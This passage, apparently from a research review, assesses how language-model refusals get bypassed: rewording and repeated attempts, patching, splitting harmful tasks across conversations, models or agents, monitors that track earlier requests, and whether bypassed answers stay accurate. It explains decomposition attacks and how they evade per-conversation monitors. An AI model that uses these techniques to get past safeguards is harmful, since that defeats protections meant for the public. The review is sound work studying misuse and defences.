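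In the Wharton study, a neutral request succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time. If repeated attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 58 per cent of the time, which is higher than the success rate for asking once with persuasion. The real figure would be lower, because refusals were far more common for some drugs than for others. Still, a person with no talent for persuasion may do about as well by asking again.

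The last row of the table is closest to what GAO's investigators did when they adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply. A refusal can help someone do this if it explains which part of the request was the problem. Such explanations are also useful to honest users, so a developer who removed them would make the chatbot less helpful to those users.

Closing the account after a few refusals would lower the chance of success in every row except the third.

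### Patches

The simplest response to a known bypass is to train the model on examples of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and pairing each version with a refusal. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations and tested the retrained model on 50 other requests.

When the refusals made up 5 per cent of the mixture, the success rate of past-tense rewording fell from 74 per cent to zero. The model had learned to recognise the phrasing on new topics. But it also refused 22 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 3 per cent. With refusals at 2 per cent of the mixture, it refused only 6 per cent of these requests, but rewording still succeeded 24 per cent of the time. More training data might well improve the trade-off, as the paper suggests, but the developer would still need to know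 about a phrasing before adding examples of it.

During a dispute over ChatGPT's images in June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained violent and sexualised images by slightly altering a widely known prompt. The altered prompt did not ask for such images. OpenAI then added safeguards against this type of prompt, and the researchers replied that they had found other ways around them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's story.

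Mindgard says a minor variation of the prompt was enough to get around OpenAI's patch. It suspects that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency. Outsiders can't check this, and Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in patches that fail. Its claim of a new bypass is plausible but unconfirmed.

A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique had also worked on Grok for Mindgard's researchers. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If each try had a 5 per cent chance of success, for example, ten tries would all fail about 60 per cent of the time.

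The chatbot had little basis for refusing in this case, because the request did not name the forbidden content. A classifier that examined the finished picture would have had much better evidence. It is unclear how much a user gained, because open-weight image generators with weaker filters already exist. The gain would be more serious if the technique could produce convincing fakes of real people, as Mindgard's founder told Axios it could.

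### Reasoning about the policy, and judging the answer

A more general approach is to have the model reason about the safety rules before it answers. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trains models to do this. Researchers give a model a request and the written policy, and record its reasoning and its answer. They discard unsafe answers, then train the model to produce the remaining ones from the request alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

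Reasoning seems to help. In Cisco's tests, turning it on cut Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate over several turns from 88 to 43 per cent, with the rest of the evaluation unchanged. But the Wharton study found that reasoning doesn't make a model immune. Past-tense rewording also worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, with success rates of 84 per cent for o1-mini and 78 per cent for o1-preview. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of those answers were less specific and would have been less useful to an attacker, an improvement that the success rate doesn't measure.

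OpenAI's safe-completion training, which grades the answer instead of the asker, keeps this reasoning step. o3 had answered the innocently worded technical request in full, but GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data. If this works generally, it should also make repeated tries less useful, because twenty rewordings that lead to the same dangerous answer should all be refused, as in the third row of the table above. This prediction is based on the method's design, and Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

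The tests measured safety on ordinary traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers to questions about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 85 per cent of o3's. They also found GPT-5 more helpful.

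GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so some of the gain may have other causes. OpenAI therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers' safety ratings for these models were much closer, at 90 and 87 per cent, and the clearer benefit was in helpfulness. The safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

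The evaluation also did not include anyone trying to defeat the training. The researchers graded four answers to each prompt separately. Averaging those grades fairly measures what a casual misuser will get, but someone who tries 20 wordings cares about the most harmful answer. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, still succeeded 25 per cent of the time.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse even general information to someone who says they want to hurt people, so a person still gains by not mentioning that intent. The reward also scores one answer at a time, so it does little to train a model to refuse when someone splits a dangerous answer into parts that are each safe enough to pass.

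## Experiments with harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

When a reworded request succeeds, the model gives an answer it should have withheld. A good enough check on the answer could stop this, however innocent the request sounds. Checking each answer doesn't stop a harmful task that has been split into parts, because each answer may be one the developer is willing to give.

Judging each request more accurately doesn't solve this problem. In the restaurant example, a rival cook and a customer with a mustard allergy can ask the same question, so a defence must either link the cook's requests to each other or withhold the answer from both people.

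Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can also split a task between models. They tried to obtain working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time on its own, even when it split the task and did every part itself. When Claude wrote the harmless code and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 43 per cent. GPT-4 judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

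### Questions that strong models refuse

To measure how much splitting a task helps a misuser, researchers need tasks that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. Older tests mostly lacked both properties. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models refused less than 0.1 per cent of a leading set of hazardous-knowledge questions.

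The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous multiple-choice questions. A question was kept only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and two weaker open-weight models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1 per cent of the questions passed, leaving 50 on biology. A smaller set had 15 questions on cybersecurity.

The attacker in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that complies with harmful requests but did no better than guessing on these questions. It split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy achieved by asking the stronger model directly and by the most successful of four other bypass methods. Each method could call the stronger model twelve times per question.

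| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best other bypass | Question split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5 resisted the other bypasses far better than the older models did, which fits with OpenAI's decision to train it on the safety of its answers. But splitting the task still worked. GPT-5 answered only about 48 per cent of the sub-questions, and the attacker managed with those answers.

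The first column makes the uplift look larger than it was, because a refusal scores zero while guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. GPT-5's help therefore raised the attacker's accuracy from about 25 to 51 per cent, not from 1 to 51. With only 50 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

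In a further test with a different pair of models, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. To check whether this was only because working through a hard question in steps improves the answer, Brown and colleagues split questions from the older set, which the stronger model was willing to answer. Splitting lowered accuracy on these questions, so it helps an attacker only by obtaining answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give. When Qwen2.5-7B answered its own sub-questions, it scored only 28 to 33 per cent, so most of the gain came from the stronger model's answers.

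The gain also shrank when the attacker started with a better model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 per cent alone and 78 per cent with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73 per cent with or without GPT-5's help, but 85 per cent with Gemini 2.5's. A Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's scores. Still, someone who can run a large open-weight model seems to gain little from GPT-5 on these questions, so GPT-5's refusals can do little to hinder them.

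### Agents that carry out the parts

Many harmful projects require more than answers to questions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks set in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat system. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

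The researchers designed the tasks so that they could be split into parts. They listed 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each a diagram in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Software filled in the outlines with actions from the list, GPT-4o turned each result into a plain request for the harmful outcome, and the researchers then checked every task.

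For the split version, GPT-4o used the harmful request and a description of the company's systems to break the task into six parts on average. The agent received each part in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. Only the changes it had already made to the company's systems carried over from one part to the next.

| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused after splitting | Completed whole task | Completed after splitting |
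|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |

After the tasks were split, the three smallest agents refused between 1.84 and 6.19 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more, but still fewer than a fifth. This way of counting favours the agents, because a task counts as refused if an agent refuses any part of it.

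Execution errors, not refusals, caused 68 to 97 per cent of the failures on split tasks. Agents sent malformed commands, misread values from earlier steps or forged records with obvious duplicate identifiers. These errors are weak protection against misuse because developers are working hard to make agents less error-prone. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 to overthinking, a tendency that may not last. Incomplete attacks can also do damage. Opus 5 completed 43 per cent of the split tasks but passed 62 per cent of the individual checks for the changes an attack had to make.

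Three classifiers judged about 97 per cent of the parts harmless when they saw each one alone. But if a task has six parts and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of setting off a classifier, the chance that at least one does is about 17 per cent.

DecompBench has no good measure of uplift. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, so they are hard for a weak model, but an attacker could choose a much stronger one. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could try to train away its refusals and then give it the whole task. The tasks also assume that the agent already has access to the company's systems, and an employee with the same access could do some of the damage by hand.

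### Defences that remember earlier requests

If the harm lies in the combination of questions, a defence needs to take earlier questions into account. Brown and colleagues first measured how well a classifier performed without this context. Their score is 0.5 for a detector that ranks cases at random and 1 for one that ranks every harmful case above every harmless one. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on other bypass attempts. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

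The researchers then gave the defence a memory of each user's 30 most suspicious requests, which a model judged together. With a larger Llama model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A developer would still struggle to use this defence, because when it was set to catch 90 per cent of cases, between 81 and 87 per cent of its flags were false alarms. Keeping the most recent requests instead of the most suspicious worked badly, because an attacker could push the revealing ones out of memory with ordinary questions.

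A split task is easier to detect when all its parts are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on agent transcripts, and those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks. But all of them were poor at flagging the harm at the right time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. A flag raised after an agent has emailed stolen data to the attacker is too late to prevent the theft, and one raised too early interrupts work that may be legitimate.

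Attackers can also spread the parts over several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) argues that defences should therefore track what a user could do with all the answers they have received, separately from what the user seems to intend. That requires the company to know which conversations belong to the same person.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor designed to work without that knowledge. It groups similar conversations from all accounts and sends the suspicious groups to a language model for review. They hid hacking tasks split into parts among a hundred times as many ordinary conversations. The monitor caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 per cent of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught 55 per cent at the same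 rate of false alarms.

The new monitor did better, but a third of the attacks still got through. On a service with a million conversations a day, its false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent would wrongly interrupt nearly 15,000 of them. The monitor's lead also shrank as ordinary traffic increased, and real services have far more than a hundred honest conversations for each attack. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught people who kept trying reworded requests, because they reused similar wordings across accounts.

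Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examined the worst case for a defender, in which nothing links an attacker's accounts. Suppose that for every attacker, nine honest people ask for the least requested piece of a harmful task, and everyone uses a new account. If neither the text nor the account history tells these ten people apart, the defence can stop every attack only by blocking all nine honest requests as well. If it blocks one in nine honest requests, it stops one attack in nine. More generally, if *D* honest requests match the least requested piece and the defence blocks *B* of them on average, then the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

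success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*.

This formula assumes that the attacker tries each piece once. Retries make the trade-off worse. The defence is much more promising if honest users keep long-standing accounts, because the defender can then be more suspicious of new accounts with little effect on everyone else.

Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to block at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. All ten defences, including one given an exact list of which request supplied which piece, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. Even a perfect understanding of the requests was therefore not enough, and the defender needs other evidence, such as verified identity, or a way to make new accounts expensive. All the tasks involved programming, where attackers can easily check that the pieces fit together. This may be harder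 in other fields.

### How permitted answers leak a forbidden one

Researchers described this problem before they had benchmarks for it. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that people can assemble forbidden content from permitted outputs, so developers should treat this as a computer security problem that better filters alone will not solve.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much someone seeking the answer to a forbidden question can learn from answers that are all permitted. It calls this person an "inferential adversary", whose success is a matter of degree and depends on what they believed beforehand. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output and succeeds only if the model produces it.

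For a question with one correct answer, let *p* be the attacker's confidence in that answer before asking the model anything, and *p′* the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

leakage = *p′* × log(*p′*/*p*).

If the attacker's confidence rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 2.0 (with natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the leakage is only 0.02, although confidence has grown ninefold in both cases. Multiplying by *p′* gives little weight to a large relative gain when the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Like uplift, leakage depends on where the person started, but it measures knowledge of an answer rather than the chance of completing a project.

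In a test on hazardous biology questions, splitting the questions into parts obtained about twice as much information as an automated rewording method when the same small model ran both attacks, and it triggered the filters less than a third as often. Brown and colleagues object that strong models willingly answer questions from this source, so the test poorly represents real misuse. Glukhov and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing questions that a classifier flags and using the same classifier as a filter.

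A developer who wants to limit total leakage has to limit each answer in advance, because an attacker can ask in separate conversations and the developer may not know what earlier answers revealed. In the simplest case the leaks add up, so a limit meant to hold over ten questions allows each answer to leak only a tenth of the total.

Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence that answers each question with some probability and otherwise returns nothing. If the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit and the developer wants at most 0.5 units to leak over ten questions, the defence can leak an average of 0.05 units per question, so it can answer only 5 per cent of the time. Honest users then get 5 per cent of the usefulness they would have had without the defence.

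A cleverer defence could do better than refusing to answer at random, but it would still face a trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that keeps leakage within a limit also restricts what honest users can learn about closely related questions. People with unrelated questions can lose much less. A limit strict enough to protect the sauce recipe would withhold more from the customer with the mustard allergy than from the customer who wants to book a table.

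To calculate the right limit from this theory, developers would need a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what attackers already believe, both of which are hard to obtain for weapons. The theorem is more useful as a warning that developers can't completely protect against splitting without hindering researchers in the same field.

### Does splitting a task already take expertise?

One objection is that splitting a task mostly helps people who need little help, because anyone who can identify the parts and combine the answers may already have much of the expertise that refusals are meant to withhold. Jones and colleagues accept this logic. They consider only attackers with limited abilities, because an attacker who could produce the harmful output unaided gains nothing from combining models.

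The experiments show that, for some tasks, software can supply expertise that the user lacks. Qwen2.5-7B could only guess at the biology questions, yet it split them into parts and assembled the answers. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 hacking experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard tasks alone, but it solved 37 to 40 per cent when it directed GPT-5.2 helpers that were not given the overall aim. A person using such a system would need to do little more than state a goal.

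These tasks were unusually easy for a coordinator that doesn't understand the subject. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so the coordinator only has to pick it out. The hacking tasks have a definite solution, and a program could check whether the system had found it. Someone planning a physical attack has neither a list of options nor a reliable check before the attempt. In one DecompBench task, the agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to every later step and reported success throughout, an error that a novice might also have missed.

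People also split tasks without meaning to. Anyone researching a project asks small questions as they come up, which takes no special skill. Brown and colleagues cite the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He could probably have found at least some of the answers with a search engine, so the case is poor evidence of uplift.

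The objection is therefore fairly convincing for long practical projects, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to ask and noticing when an answer is wrong. It is much weaker for computer tasks, where software can plan the work and test the result. In these experiments, models did the splitting and reassembly that a novice would have to do. To find out which tasks the objection applies to, researchers would have to give novices a difficult open-ended task and compare those who can split it among chatbots with those who have only a search engine.

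## How accurate the answers are after a refusal is bypassed

A person who gets past a refusal still needs a correct answer. An attack success rate is weak evidence that they got one, because it counts the answers a judge accepted, and some judges accept almost anything that isn't a refusal.

The crudest way to judge whether a bypass worked is to search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count a success if there are none. An answer can pass this test even if it is vague, wrong, off-topic or incoherent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight bypasses on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One bypass, which translated the requests into little-spoken languages, had a success rate of 96.0 per cent by phrase search, but only 2.7 per cent by an AI judge that also scored how specific and convincing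 the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers were just the request translated back into English.

### StrongREJECT and the errors of automated judges

Two years earlier, Souly, Lu and colleagues found the same problem with the same kind of bypass in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). An earlier paper claimed that the bypass succeeded against GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and printed the beginning of an alarming answer about explosives. When Souly and colleagues reran the bypass, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent, and the full answers about explosives contained nothing a person could act on.

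They built a test called StrongREJECT to measure how useful an answer is to the person asking. It has 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers. An AI judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

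To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people score 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase search gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ones, and an older GPT-4 judge gave scores 0.21 higher. StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01.

Many papers had claimed success rates near 100 per cent for their bypasses, but most of the 37 methods that Souly and colleagues ran against GPT-4o were much weaker than that. Only ten had an average score above 0.20, and the best averaged 0.74. Taking the best method for each question raised the average to 0.95, so someone willing to try them one after another would usually have found one that worked.

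Later studies also lowered published success rates. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, broke each harmful question into parts and scored the answer to each. Under this scoring, the success rate of one bypass of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93 to 69 per cent. For every bypass they tested, at most a quarter of the successes were full answers, and the rest were partial. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, checked answers by hand and found that judges based on GPT-4 overstated success by 27 per cent on average. They sorted the failures into refusals and answers that were irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. Incorrect answers are probably the hardest for an AI judge to catch, because the judge must know the subject.

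Judges can also miss real successes. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one classifier found no successes for a bypass that wraps the request in fiction, while the AI judge put the success rate at 37 per cent. Nobody had labelled those answers independently, so it is unclear which was more accurate. Readers therefore can't correct published success rates by lowering them all by the same amount.

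Souly and colleagues suspected that judges were overstating the success of bypasses partly because bypasses make models less capable. To test this, they applied the bypasses to requests that the models would have answered anyway: harmful requests to an open-weight model that already answered them, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the bypasses that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

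### Measuring the jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT's judge has no answer key, so it can give a high score to a fluent but wrong answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them. Its main experiments had three steps.

1. They measured how often an unguarded model answered correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 79.2 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity right, and 93.9 per cent of 1,000 grade-school maths problems.
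2. They made the model refuse the subject, either by instructing it to or by training it on examples of refusals. It then refused more than 95 per cent of the maths problems.
3. They bypassed the refusal and measured the accuracy of the answers they obtained.

The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model lost:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If accuracy falls from 80 to 56 per cent, the tax is 24/80, or 30 per cent.

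Accuracy after a bypass covers only the questions that the model answered, so a bypass that rarely works can still have a tax of zero. It makes sense to measure how often a bypass works separately from how accurate the answers are, because an attacker can see a refusal and try again but may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

On multiple-choice questions, the tax can understate how much knowledge the model loses in a bypass, because correct guesses raise the score. Suppose the questions in the example above have four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. In that case it knew 73 per cent of the answers before the bypass and 41 per cent after it, a loss of 44 per cent, compared with a tax of 30 per cent.

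Nikolić and colleagues tested eight ways of bypassing refusals on five benchmarks covering biology and mathematics. The two baselines were an added instruction that cancelled the refusal and retraining that removed it. A third method gave the model a long series of examples in which an AI answers forbidden questions, and a fourth translated the question. Two searched automatically for text that makes a model begin by agreeing, and two used another AI model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the accuracy losses they reported for six of these methods on Llama 3.1 70B.

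| Bypass | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Added instruction | none |
| Retraining | little |
| Long series of examples | little |
| Translation | over 40% on the hardest maths |
| Rewriting by another model, exploring several branches | over 40% on the hardest maths |
| Rewriting by another model, one version after another | 91% on grade-school maths, over 80% on the hardest |

With the last method, the share of grade-school problems the model solved fell from 94 per cent to about 8 per cent. How often a bypass worked did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. The loss was not consistently larger on harder problems, and it was about as large for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for the smaller ones.

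Souly and colleagues had rated the method in the last row among the most effective they tested. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a maths problem is ruined if the rewrite drops one number, while a general question can survive much looser paraphrasing. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but that doesn't rule out such errors. StrongREJECT may also have given high scores to answers that were convincing but wrong. Chu and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of this method's successes on one small model were full answers, which suggests that it is easy to overestimate how useful its answers are.

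### From school maths to dangerous subjects

The refusals in most of these experiments were artificial. The two baseline bypasses undid restrictions that the researchers had just added. An ordinary chatbot customer can't rewrite the company's instructions or retrain its model. Giving the model a long series of examples requires no such access and also reduced accuracy only slightly, but it worked less than a fifth of the time on the biology questions.

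To test real refusals, Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of them because of its own safety training. As a control, the researchers rewrote the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could still solve. Some bypasses got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent, much less than the worst loss on Llama. Because the questions still tested maths, the experiment is better evidence that bypassing real refusals can reduce accuracy than of how much accuracy would fall on questions about weapons.

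Attackers have no reason to use the bypass that reduces accuracy most. They may not know which one reduces it least, since wrong answers are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject, but they could first test each bypass on harmless questions, as the researchers did. The smallest loss of accuracy among the bypasses that work is therefore a better guide to the risk from a determined misuser than the average loss. The average may be closer to the loss for a casual misuser who uses the first bypass they find.

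### Whether the tax has shrunk

The Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, measured the loss of accuracy after a bypass in five newer Claude models. The researchers applied 28 bypasses to harmless science questions, mostly in biology. In each test, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best result, assuming an attacker would do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when it reasoned at maximum effort.

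| Test | Haiku 4.5, no bypass | Haiku 4.5, bypassed | Opus 4.6, no bypass | Opus 4.6, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 65% | 39% | 92% | 87% |
| Hazardous biology | 82% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Virology | 48% | 33% | 72% | 67% |
| Laboratory protocols | 54% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| DNA cloning | 58% | 40% | 97% | 73% |

Within this family of models and for these bypasses, stronger models clearly lose less accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from size. The results probably differ because the two teams used different bypasses. Of the 28 bypasses that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 put the request into a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. A stronger model can decode the cipher, but it can't recover a number that another model dropped while rewriting the question. Zhu and colleagues tested no bypasses that used another model in this way, so their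 results don't show whether the methods that reduced accuracy most in 2025 now reduce it less.

Some bypasses still made answers much less accurate in 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two elaborate methods that attackers had used to get past Anthropic's older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other, relative losses of 56 and 34 per cent. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues later reported an automated attack that evaded newer classifiers nearly every time, with Opus 4.6 at maximum effort losing about 2 per cent of its accuracy.

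Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers making a safety case should not count on a bypass making answers less accurate. This seems right for questions with short answers. Their evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions, and they assume that the result carries over to harmful ones. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, but such an incident does not show how many of the model's answers were right.

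### Longer tasks

Small losses in accuracy can add up when a project has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and a project needs ten correct steps in a row. Without a bypass, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the bypass reduces accuracy by a relative 7.7 per cent, each step is right 83 per cent of the time and the chance for the whole project falls to about 16 per cent, less than half of what it was. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The loss would be smaller if a person or an agent noticed and fixed mistakes along the way.

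In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks to an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. Nine bypasses lowered its score by an average of 40 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for Opus 4.6 on the short questions. The loss ranged from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent depending on the bypass, so an attacker who chose the best one would again have lost almost no accuracy. The researchers had to adapt the bypasses to agents themselves, and a more skilled attacker might lose less accuracy. The agent also often dropped the cipher it was supposed to use, so a monitor would have caught many of these attempts.

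### A lower tax and a higher uplift are different things

The tax compares a model's accuracy with and without a bypass, but uplift depends on how the bypassed model compares with the best alternative, which may be an open-weight model with its refusals removed. On the DNA cloning questions, reasoning at maximum effort raised Opus 4.6's tax from 17 to 25 per cent, but it also made the model so much better at the task that its accuracy after a bypass rose from 63 to 73 per cent. An attacker would therefore prefer the maximum-effort version despite its higher tax. On all five tests, that version was also more accurate after a bypass than Claude Sonnet 4.5 was without one.

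A given loss of accuracy probably protects more against novices than against experts, because novices are less able to notice mistakes. Only trials with people can show how much protection it gives.

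## Two trials of what novices achieve with a chatbot

Two trials published in February 2026 have results that seem to conflict on how much chatbots help novices with biology. In one, novices worked on written questions and computer tasks, and those with chatbots were right more than three times as often as those with only the internet. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those with chatbots were no more likely to finish the work.

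### Biology questions at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, and the researchers randomly decided who could use chatbots for it.

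The tasks came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In some, participants had to work out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. They had an hour and a half for many of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest computer task. Those with chatbots could compare several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The comparison group searched the web and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

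Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4-fold. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 4.16, which its abstract misdescribes as novices with chatbots being 4.16 times more accurate. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the error. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so at 5 per cent accuracy they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 per cent. The two measures are fairly close here because correct answers were rare. If accuracy had risen from 50 to 80 per cent, the odds ratio would have been 4, but accuracy would have risen only 1.6-fold.

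The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without chatbots is 5 per cent, that range implies an accuracy of 12 to 27 per cent with them, so the uplift on these questions was substantial even at the low end. Novices without chatbots scored so low partly because several benchmarks gave credit only for picking out every correct statement in a list. On one such test, of virology troubleshooting, novices without chatbots scored 5.1 per cent and those with chatbots scored 27.7 per cent.

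Experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent on the same test, and novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question on most of these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. More practised users could probably have gained more from the models. Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. Those with chatbots were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they were completely confident.

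### What the 89.6 per cent counts

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with chatbots gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and infer that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use. This is much weaker evidence than measuring whether participants bypassed the safeguards.

After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone. The suggested topics included moments when a chatbot had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none mentioned refusals. An AI model then marked the notes that described a struggle with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6 per cent are the participants with no marked notes. They may have got past refusals easily, but they may also have met none, switched to a chatbot that answered, or not thought a refusal worth mentioning.

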